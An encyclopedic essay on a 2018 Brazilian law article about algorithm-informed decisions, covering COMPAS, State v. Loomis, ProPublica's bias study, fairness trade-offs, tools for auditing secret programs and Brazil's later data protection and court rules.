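# "Arbitrium ex machina": Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart's 2018 article on decisions informed by algorithms

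## COMPAS and the Loomis case, 2013 to 2017

"Arbitrium ex machina" is a Brazilian law article about decisions made with the help of computer programs. The title means roughly "Judgment from the machine", and the Portuguese subtitle translates as "overview, risks and the need to regulate algorithm-informed decisions". Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, wrote it with Daniel Becker and Erik Navarro Wolkart. It appeared in September 2018 in the journal Revista dos Tribunais, volume 107, number 995, starting on page 635. Its examples include COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and *State v. Loomis*, the case in which a Wisconsin man challenged its use in his sentencing.

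An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task. ConJur (2023), a Brazilian legal news site, compares it to the rules a company follows when it makes a decision. An algorithm-informed decision is one that a person makes with the help of a program's output, such as a score or a recommendation. In an automated decision, the program decides the individual case without a person. A judge who reads a risk score before passing sentence is making an algorithm-informed decision. The distinction is not always clear, because a judge who always followed the score would be deciding in name only. Much of *Loomis* concerns how to keep judges from coming to rely on the score in this way.

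### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe developed it in the late 1990s to help corrections staff plan and manage cases, not to help judges sentence defendants (Katyal 2019, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Its scores draw on 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff answer the rest from criminal records.

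The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016; 881 N.W.2d 749) gives the fullest public account of COMPAS's output. A COMPAS report has a needs part, which covers matters such as housing, employment and substance abuse, and a risk part. The risk part is a chart with three bars, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

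A score of eight ranks the defendant by comparison with people whose data look similar, and does not mean that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. This method can produce odd results. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned its staff that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record.

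Northpointe treated the calculation as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or turned them into scores. Some of the structure was public, though. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the company's guide for practitioners gives the violent-risk score as a simple weighted sum of five variables, one of which is age. In May 2016 Northpointe also gave the news organisation ProPublica the basics of its formula, which included education level and whether the defendant had a job, but withheld the specific calculations. A weighted sum is not hard to follow once the weights are known, so for the violent-risk score at least, secrecy kept outsiders from checking the arithmetic.

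### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him, as a repeat offender, with five counts: recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and two firearms offences. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to the two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving without consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", a Wisconsin practice that lets the judge consider dropped charges when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the remaining charges.

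Before sentencing, the trial court ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three risk measures. The report included a caution against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether the offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years on two charges, out of a maximum total of seventeen and a half. Six of the eleven years were confinement and five were supervision after release.

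Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that COMPAS was not built for decisions about prison and that the sentencing court did not know whether it was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused the request and said that the scores had only corroborated a view formed on other grounds and that the sentence would have been the same without them. The court of appeals then referred the question to the state's supreme court.

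Loomis made three arguments there, all under the constitutional right to due process. The first was that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody can test the accuracy of a secret formula. He relied on earlier cases in which courts had sentenced people using reports that the defence never saw. The justices thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could correct those answers and argue from other facts that the scores were wrong. This met only part of his complaint, because he still had no way to dispute how much weight the formula gave to an arrest.

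The justices also had no settled evidence that the scores were accurate. A 2012 New York study had found the reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second Californian study, in 2010, concluded that COMPAS was reliable but that its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not yet tested the program on its own population.

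Loomis's second argument was that a score drawn from group data denies the defendant an individualized sentence. The justices agreed that there would be a problem if the score decided the sentence. But they reasoned that a score used as one factor among several gave the judge more information about the defendant. They expected judges to set aside a score that did not fit the defendant, much as corrections staff do. The corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

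The third argument concerned gender. Because the program's workings were secret, the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that it scored men and women alike and then compared each with others of the same sex. The justices did not settle which was right. They said that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both, and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which would have required a different legal test.

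On July 13, 2016 the court upheld the sentence without a dissent. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, it held, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits in writing, along with five warnings:

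- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample that nobody has yet checked against Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
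- Northpointe made COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices concluded that Judge Horne had given the score "little or no weight". That is a generous reading, because Horne named the risk tools at sentencing as one of three reasons for refusing probation and only later said they had made no difference. But Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if COMPAS had not been mentioned. The court therefore did not have to deal with a case in which the score had clearly changed the sentence.

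Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. At oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," yet it had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

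Loomis petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in October 2016. He asked whether the tool's secrecy violated due process and whether its use of gender and race did, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The claim about race was new, since his argument in Wisconsin had been about gender. In March 2017 the justices invited the federal government to give its view, which it did in May, and on June 26 they declined to hear the case. Their refusal left the constitutional question open outside Wisconsin. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017) said the question would have to wait "for some other case".

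### ProPublica's study and Northpointe's reply

The Wisconsin warning about minority offenders drew on a study that ProPublica had published on May 23, 2016, after the oral argument in *Loomis* and only weeks before the ruling. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release while a case was pending. They then matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. A check of 400 random cases found matching errors in 3.75% of them.

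To compare errors, ProPublica used the 7,214 people with two full years of records and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders scored medium or high, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders scored low.

| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
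| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Critics objected that counting medium scores made the threshold too low. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew. In a separate statistical model that adjusted for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Overall, 61% of the program's predictions were correct.

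Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, citing the last row of the table. It argued that a high-risk flag should indicate the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the person's race, and the program's flags roughly did. Other researchers who answered ProPublica made the closely related point that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. A judge has some reason to prefer this test, because the judge knows the score but does not yet know who will reoffend, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's test.

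Both sides were right about their own measure, as a made-up example shows. The program assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people later reoffend, and in the second, 300 do. The program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
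| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, which is Northpointe's test, and the program finds the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. More of that group's members reoffend, so it receives more flags and therefore more mistaken ones, which are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. If the designers required the program to flag 40% of non-reoffenders in both groups without catching fewer reoffenders, it would have to flag 280 non-reoffenders in the second group alongside the 180 reoffenders. A flag in that group would then be right only 39% of the time, and the program would fail Northpointe's test.

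Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* for the share of flagged people who do, and *FPR* and *FNR* for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For the first group this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%, and for the second 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17%. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different values of *p*, they cannot have the same rates for both types of error, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. The reoffending rates in the Broward data were 51% and 39%, so some imbalance in the error rates was bound to appear if Northpointe's test held.

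The formula does not determine which measure a court ought to care about. It also takes the reoffending rates as given, but the Broward records contain only arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that "means the same" for both groups indicates only the same risk of arrest.

Researchers have continued to study the Broward data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year sample. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used methods meant to separate cause from correlation and concluded that race itself raises the scores. However, they treat the Broward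 records as COMPAS's training data, when the records contain scores that the finished program produced years after Northpointe built it. They describe COMPAS as still widely used in the United States, and Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents it as part of its Northpointe product line.

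## What the 2018 article argues about algorithms and their risks

This account of the article relies on *Accountability de Algoritmos*, a 2019 paper that Ferrari wrote alone. In it, she credits the 2018 article with a story about New York schoolteachers, the view that opacity is the most serious worry about learners, and a definition of a comprehensible algorithm. A learner is a program that derives its decision rule from data. Opacity is the difficulty of finding out or understanding how a program reached its output. Other claims attributed to Ferrari below are from her 2019 paper, and Becker and Wolkart may not have shared them.

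### The examples

Ferrari writes briefly that New York State had begun to use software to evaluate teachers in some public schools and to recommend dismissing those who fell below expectations. The software recommended dismissing some teachers whom parents and pupils rated very highly.

The American mathematician Cathy O'Neil gave more detail in a talk that Ferrari lists among her sources. In the Portuguese transcript, *A era da fe cega em big data deve acabar* (2024), O'Neil recalls hearing in 2011 from Kiri Soares, the head of a Brooklyn secondary school, that a secret "value-added model" was scoring her teachers. Soares had asked her contact at the Department of Education for the formula and was told that it was mathematics and she would not understand it. The New York Post then obtained the teachers' names and scores through a freedom of information request and published them. O'Neil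 filed the same kind of request for the formula and source code, but officials refused. She later learned that nobody in New York City had access to the formula or understood it. The harm O'Neil describes in New York is public shaming, whereas Ferrari describes dismissals.

Ferrari discusses two other cases. In the first, Joy Buolamwini, a computer science student, was using openly available face recognition software to build a robot that could play peekaboo. The software worked on her friends but failed to detect the face of Buolamwini, who is Black. She finished the project by wearing a white mask or having her roommate stand in for her. Years later, while visiting a startup in Hong Kong, she found that its program also failed on her because it used the same underlying software. The second case is *Loomis*, which Ferrari considers the most sensitive of all.

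### Programmed algorithms and learners

The authors classify algorithms by who writes the rule. In what they call a programmed algorithm, a person has written every step. An example would be a program that adds a fixed charge for each day a payment is late. Whoever wrote it can say exactly why a customer owes a given sum.

People give a learner data and the result they want, and the program produces the rule that leads from one to the other. Ferrari traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that simulating a child's mind, which can learn, would be more productive than programming an adult's. She divides learners into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning.

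In supervised learning, people label the examples first. A bank that wants a program to approve loans gives it the credit histories of past customers, each labeled as a good or bad credit risk. During training, the program compares its answers with the labels and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. It can then classify new applicants.

In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in unlabelled data, for instance by sorting thousands of court filings by similar wording into groups that nobody defined beforehand. Ferrari mistakenly gives the convolutional neural network, a type of program common in image recognition and medical diagnosis, as an example. "Convolutional" describes how the network is built, and people can train such a network with or without labels, though they usually use labels for image recognition.

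An experiment by Ricardo Silveira Ribeiro, a lawyer for Brazil's federal government, shows this. In *Inteligência artificial, Direito e equidade algorítmica* (2022), he trained a convolutional network to recognise cats, using a public collection of labelled photos, 4,978 of dogs and 2,371 of cats. He kept back 30% of the photos for testing. The network gave a 100% probability of "cat" to an ordinary cat photo and 99.84% to one in which the cat's face was hidden. It gave only 4.4% to a child's drawing of a cat, because it had been trained only on photos.

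In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes its behaviour to earn more rewards. Ferrari cites a 2015 experiment in which one algorithm reached a high level in 49 Atari games using only the screen's pixels and the score. She places the work at the University of Toronto, though the researchers were at Google DeepMind in London. She also describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first studied positions from strong human players and then improved by playing simulated games. Ferrari calls this later stage "unsupervised", which confuses her categories of unsupervised and reinforcement learning, since the program was learning from wins and losses.

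A designer who leaves data unlabelled still chooses which data to use and can check whom the data leave out. Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart therefore make a mistake when they write that people do not control the inputs in unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and this mistake affects the argument that follows.

### The case for putting opacity first

The central argument runs as follows:

1. The author of a programmed algorithm chose each step and can therefore explain any result.
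2. A learner forms its own rule. Its source code contains the method of learning, and the rule emerges only when that method has worked through the data.
3. The rule may combine hundreds or thousands of conditions in complicated ways, more than a person can follow.
4. Someone who looks at the output, even the programmer, therefore cannot work back to the reasons for it.
5. If the reasons were visible, people could quickly spot a gap in the data, a badly chosen criterion or a forbidden factor. Because they are not, the fault goes unnoticed.

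According to Ferrari, the 2018 article ranks opacity as the greatest concern about using learners to make decisions, ahead of flawed training data and discriminatory effects, however bad those may be. Ferrari adds that people tend to regard a program's results as "scientific" and so question them too little.

The article also set a standard for explainability, under which an algorithm is comprehensible only if people can state the logic of a specific decision, for example by explaining how particular inputs influenced it. A general description of how the program works would not be enough. The sociologist Elena Esposito (2022), in *Transparência versus explicação*, likewise treats machine learning techniques as opaque and considers the interpretability of their work the crucial question.

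The third step is too broad. Ferrari holds that even the simplest supervised learning algorithms are hard to understand unless someone has designed them to be understood. Yet a bank could use a learning algorithm to work out from data how many points to give for income, age and late payments, then print the resulting rule on one page that any customer could read. Ferrari later accepts that some techniques are much less opaque than others, so the argument is really about complex learning algorithms.

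She also writes that a learning algorithm changes its own structure while it operates. Some do, but many, like Ribeiro's cat program, stop learning before anyone uses them. Such a program gives the same answer to the same input, however hard its rule is to read, so an outsider who can run it can change one input at a time and watch the output. This partly meets the article's own standard, because it shows how an input influenced a specific decision without requiring anyone to follow the whole rule.

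By late 2026, researchers could link some of the internal activity of large neural networks to concepts that people recognise, but they could not yet fully explain how a large model reaches a particular answer.

### Does opacity explain the harm?

In Buolamwini's case, as Ferrari herself says, the harm came from the data, because the software had learned from too narrow a range of faces. Opacity may have hidden the cause of the failure, though not the failure itself, which Buolamwini noticed as soon as she tried the program. But the main thing missing was a test on varied faces, which needs only the program's answers. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later ran such a test on commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Ribeiro reports that they found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

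The teachers' case supports the authors better. Ferrari blames wrong criteria, and a published formula with the same criteria would have produced the same bad scores. But secrecy also did harm. Teachers who could not see the formula could not show where it went wrong, and being told that it was mathematics gave them no reasoning to dispute.

A readable rule does not prevent discrimination either. A program that openly adds points for each earlier arrest will score people higher if the police arrest their group more readily. Chouldechova's formula for error rates also applies to any program, readable or not. Publishing every weight in COMPAS would not have changed the gap between Black and white defendants.

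The authors' order is therefore hard to defend as a ranking of causes, but it makes more sense as a ranking of what should worry a court. A court owes each defendant reasons for the decision in their case, and a statistical study of thousands of cases cannot provide them. Without seeing the formula, ProPublica could find a pattern in Broward County but could not tell whether a particular person's score was wrong. Ribeiro, who is much more optimistic about these programs, concedes that the usual fairness tests compare groups and cannot settle whether a program discriminated against a specific defendant.

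### The retelling of Loomis

Ferrari's account of *Loomis* departs from the court's opinion in several places.

| Ferrari | Wisconsin Supreme Court |
|---|---|
| Loomis stole a car and was involved in a shooting. | He admitted driving a car without the owner's consent and fleeing an officer, and denied any part in the shooting. |
| The score led to the refusal of release before trial. | The COMPAS report arrived after the guilty plea, and the judge refused probation. |
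| The judge adopted the program's assessment without adding any analysis. | The judge gave other reasons as well. |
| Loomis asked the court for access to the criteria behind his score. | He asked for a new sentencing hearing. |
| Ethnicity contributed significantly to the risk assessment. | His due process claims concerned accuracy, individual treatment and gender. |

The second error may come from translation, since the Portuguese for release before trial, *liberdade provisória*, is easy to confuse with "probation". The third matters more because it makes a decision informed by an algorithm seem almost automated. Besides the score, Judge Horne cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, he also warned Loomis that he would treat the shooting charges as "a serious, aggravating factor". He later explained that he had himself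 judged Loomis's story inconsistent with the facts and given more weight to the prosecution's.

Like Ferrari, the legal technology company CloudNine simplified the case, writing on its blog that Loomis had received six years because of his score. A weaker version of the worry is still reasonable, since Horne did name the risk tools when he ruled out probation. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected a high score to make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal, whatever the court's instructions. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that this is because judges are anxious about predicting who will reoffend and the scores offer a potential solution.

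The claim about ethnicity has weaker support. ProPublica compared error rates among defendants in Florida, which does not establish that Northpointe put race into the formula, let alone that race raised Loomis's score. According to Ribeiro, the program did not explicitly use race but mirrored racial differences in arrests. Ferrari could have made that more limited claim. Her stronger claim also conflicts with her own argument, because if outsiders could not see how the formula weighed its inputs, they could not know that ethnicity had counted.

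*Loomis* is an awkward example of how machine learning can make algorithms opaque. The violent-risk score, at least, was a simple weighted sum, and it was opaque because Northpointe kept its details secret.

### Ribeiro's case for using biased programs

Ribeiro accepts that programs that learn from data reproduce discrimination, and describes how they can make it worse. If a company has favoured men in the past, a program trained on its records will recommend men, and each new hire adds to the data that favours them. He cites the 2018 article on the risks of artificial intelligence, which he sees as a reason to regulate it. But he argues that concerns like those in the article don't justify rejecting these programs, because the alternative is human judgment, which also has faults.

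Ribeiro writes that people decide without reflection and inconsistently. Judges may give Black defendants harsher sentences because of stereotypes they are unaware of. He also cites a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, in which rulings in favour of prisoners became much rarer just before a meal break and recovered after it. The study is weaker support than he suggests, because its conclusion depends on the order of the cases, which may not have been random.

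Ribeiro's best evidence is a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. They examined 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and estimated that a suitable model could have cut the jailing rate by 42%, because it would have identified the dangerous defendants more accurately than the judges did. Ribeiro also cites older research in which statistical models matched or beat human experts at tasks from diagnosing disease to predicting wine prices. He concludes that where a program performs at least as well as people, there is no reason in principle not to use it, alone or alongside them.

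If he is right about accuracy, the authors cannot answer him just by pointing to bias, because a biased program that wrongly jails fewer people, including fewer Black people, does less harm than the judges it assists. The objection that programs are opaque is not enough either, because judges are opaque too, and nobody can look inside Horne's mind to check how much the score counted. The authors can reply that a judge's written reasons, even if incomplete, give an appeal court something to examine. They can also point to scale, since a prejudiced judge affects one courtroom, while Buolamwini encountered the same faulty software on two continents.

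Ribeiro's other main argument is that people can correct a program. They can retrain a face recognition system on darker skin, or remove the influence of race and gender from the data. This assumes that somebody finds the fault. Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart have their strongest answer on this point, and Ribeiro partly supplies it. He notes that when a judge jails a defendant as dangerous, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The most serious kind of mistake therefore can't be seen directly in the results, and researchers can estimate its frequency only indirectly. The 42% figure also depends on such estimates. For the jailed defendant, examining the reasons for the score may be the only way to discover that it was wrong.

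Ribeiro suggests that courts could combine a program's score with a separate assessment by a human expert. If the two differed widely, the judge would know that the case was unusual and needed more attention. But to decide between them, the judge would need to know how each was reached, and the 2018 article's standard would require the program to come with an explanation of its score.

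## The call for regulation and Brazil's rules since 2018

Ferrari, Becker and Wolkart call for regulation of algorithm-informed decisions in the subtitle of "Arbitrium ex machina", but it is harder to establish which rules they wanted. Ferrari's 2019 paper attributes no proposed law or regulator to the article. The article's standard for explainability comes closest to a rule. A legislature could adopt it by requiring anyone who uses a learner to help decide a person's case to be able to state how particular inputs influenced the result.

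Tutt (2017) had already proposed a more ambitious model in *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits for damages would not be enough to deal with the harms of complex algorithms. He called for a federal agency named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The new agency would sort algorithms by their potential for harm and keep dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe.

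Ferrari cites this paper, and her footnote says she consulted it on June 7, 2018, three months before the article appeared, so she probably knew of the proposal in time to take it up. But in 2019 she cites Tutt only when remarking that algorithms are becoming more complex and starting to interact, and she does not mention an agency. She writes that the way to make algorithms explainable lies outside the law and that nobody has found it yet. No foreign legal system had a solution that Brazil could copy. This is compatible with the earlier call for regulation if the law sets the duty and computer scientists work out how to meet it.

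### Why publishing the source code is not enough

Much of the legal debate had been about whether companies should have to publish their source code despite trade secrecy. Ferrari thinks scholars waste effort on this conflict, and calls the demand for source code the "fallacy of transparency". Following Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, she divides transparency into access and comprehensibility, and argues that comprehensibility matters more.

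Her reason is that a learner's source code does not contain the rule it learned. Suppose two banks use the same short program, which searches past loans for the monthly income that best separates customers who repaid from those who did not. The program might settle on 2,000 reais at one bank and 5,000 at the other. An applicant earning 3,000 would then get a loan from the first bank but not the second, and the published code, identical at both, would not show why.

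The argument works against publishing source code alone, but trade secrecy still matters. If the banks also published the cutoff their programs had learned, anyone could understand the refusal. A large neural network's learned values would be much harder to read, but an outsider who had them could at least run the program and test it. A company can claim both the code and the learned values as trade secrets, as Northpointe did with the weights in COMPAS.

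Ferrari also recommends that designers plan for accountability from the start, because it is difficult to add controls to a system designed without them. She asks, but does not answer, whether a government could legitimately use an opaque learning algorithm for sensitive decisions when it could have used "semantic" artificial intelligence, which can be structured to justify its choices. To answer fully, one would have to decide how much accuracy a government should give up for a program that people can understand.

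### Four tools for checking a secret program

For more practical help, Ferrari turns to *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 paper by Joshua Kroll and colleagues. They describe four tools for what they call procedural regularity, which means, among other things, that the same decision policy applies to everyone. All four tools can work while parts of the program stay secret, but Ferrari acknowledges that they do not guarantee a fair result.

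**Software verification** establishes that a program always has a stated property, called an invariant. A bank might prove, for example, that its program always gives the same answer to two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. Ferrari describes verification as examining the program while it runs, but running a program checks only the cases someone tries. A guarantee for every case usually requires mathematical analysis of the code. Even a complete proof covers only the property the bank chose. The program could still disadvantage women through an input that tends to differ between the sexes, such as career breaks, and a refused applicant would not learn from the proof what had counted against her.

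**Cryptographic commitments** work like a sealed envelope. An agency combines its decision policy with a random number *r* and puts both through a function *H* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It then publishes only the result:

c = H(policy, r).

Later the agency reveals the policy and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the agency has changed the policy in the meantime, the result will not match *c*. Ferrari's example is a tax authority that wants to hide its criteria for flagging suspicious returns, because taxpayers would otherwise adapt to them. She expects the certainty of later disclosure to discourage officials from using discriminatory criteria. That depends on people being able to understand the criteria once they are disclosed. If the policy is a complex machine-learning model, the public can confirm that it is the original without understanding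 it. The commitment alone also does not prove that the agency used that policy in actual cases.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** can fill that last gap. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person can prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again, and the person says whether they have changed places. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ but does not learn which one is red.

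Ferrari illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with two millionaires in a restaurant who want the richer one to pay without either revealing how much they have. Her example belongs to a different technique, secure joint computation. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 as the millionaires' problem. Each millionaire contributes a secret number, and together they compute an answer that neither knew before, whereas in a zero-knowledge proof one side already knows the fact and convinces the other of it.

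The maker of a risk-scoring program could commit to its formula and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score, showing that the committed formula produced it from the defendant's recorded answers. In a case like *Loomis*, this would rule out a calculation error or a special formula for one defendant while keeping the formula secret. To that extent, the method supports Ferrari's view that accountability and trade secrecy need not conflict. But the defendant would still not know how much weight the formula gave an arrest and so, like Loomis, could not dispute that weight.

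**Fair random choices** protect decisions that involve a lottery. Two officials can each commit to a secret number, then reveal both and use the sum to make the draw, so that neither can choose a number in response to the other's. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for the US visa lottery, which some programmers believe insiders could hypothetically rig. Brazilian courts could use it too, because the country's civil procedure code requires them to assign cases to judges at random. It is of little use for a risk score, which involves no draw.

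None of the four tools meets the 2018 article's standard, because a person can have proof that a program followed its rule and still be unable to state the logic of the decision. The tools are better suited to detecting cheating and malfunction than to explaining a learning algorithm.

### The data protection law

Brazil adopted its general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018, a month before "Arbitrium ex machina" appeared, so the paper cannot have influenced the law's original text. Article 20 gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions affected their interests. The right expressly covered decisions that define someone's professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the company or public body responsible must also give clear information about the criteria and procedures it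 used. It may withhold trade secrets, but the national data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

In December 2018, before the law took effect, a provisional measure removed the words "by a natural person", so a person no longer had to carry out the review. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. The right to a review remains, but a bank can now have another program review a refused application.

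In his undergraduate law thesis, *Viés algorítmico e discriminação*, Carvalho (2020) contrasts this with the European Union, which expressly provides for human review. He argues that such review is perhaps the best tool currently available against algorithmic discrimination. It would help when the mistake is visible in a single file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch, because it often shows up only when someone compares many cases. A reviewer who cannot see how the program weighed the inputs may also have little basis for disagreeing with the result.

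Article 20's right to information and audit power partly address the authors' concerns about opacity and bias. But a company might describe its "criteria and procedures" only in general terms, which would not meet the paper's standard for a specific decision. The word "solely" is a bigger limitation, because it excludes most algorithm-informed decisions. A Brazilian in Loomis's position could not rely on Article 20, because a judge would still have passed the sentence. The LGPD also does not apply when the state processes data exclusively for public security or for investigating and prosecuting crimes.

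### The CNJ's rules for courts

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), which oversees and sets administrative rules for most of Brazil's courts, dealt with algorithm-informed decisions more directly. Its Resolution 332 of August 2020 required courts to check an artificial intelligence model for prejudice before using it. If they found discriminatory bias and could not remove it, they had to stop using the model. Judges had to be free to review the model's proposal and the data behind it, and to reject the proposal. Courts had to tell the parties in plain language that they were using such a model and that its proposals did not bind the judge.

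On opacity, the resolution required any decision that a program proposed to come with a "satisfactory" explanation that a human authority could audit. For programs that help judges prepare rulings, Article 19 also required courts choosing a technique to give the most weight to whether it could explain the steps that led to the result. This closely resembles Ferrari's suggestion that governments should prefer explainable techniques for sensitive decisions, but it does not establish that the CNJ took the idea from her or from the 2018 article. The resolution's preamble refers to the European ethical charter on artificial intelligence in judicial systems.

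Article 23 discouraged the use of artificial intelligence in criminal cases, especially for predictive decisions, but the resolution did not ban predictive scores. The article made exceptions for tasks such as calculating sentences and checking whether a defendant is a repeat offender. Looking up earlier convictions is different from forecasting new crimes, as COMPAS does, but the CNJ still required that the tool not point to a conclusion worse for the defendant than the judge would have reached without it. Nobody can observe what that conclusion would have been, just as nobody could test Judge Horne's claim that the score had made no difference.

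In March 2025, the CNJ replaced the 2020 rules with Resolution 615. Under the resolution, courts may not develop or use systems that evaluate people's personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or the likelihood of reoffending as part of the reasoning for a judicial decision. They also may not rank people by behaviour or social situation to assess the plausibility of their claims or testimony. The resolution also bans systems whose results people cannot review or change.

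The ban on predicting reoffending is stricter than the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consider a score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Under the ban, nobody has to work out how far a score influenced a judge, at least where the judge cites it. The wording is less clear about a score that a judge sees but leaves out of the written reasons. Because the CNJ regulates courts, the resolution does not stop a police force from using similar software.

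The resolution divides the systems it permits into two risk categories. High-risk uses include profiling people's behaviour, weighing evidence, classifying facts as crimes and concluding how the law applies to particular facts. Courts must assess the likely effects of these systems, audit them regularly and monitor them continuously. Low-risk uses include routine procedural steps and supporting texts for rulings, provided the judge supervises the work and produces the final version.

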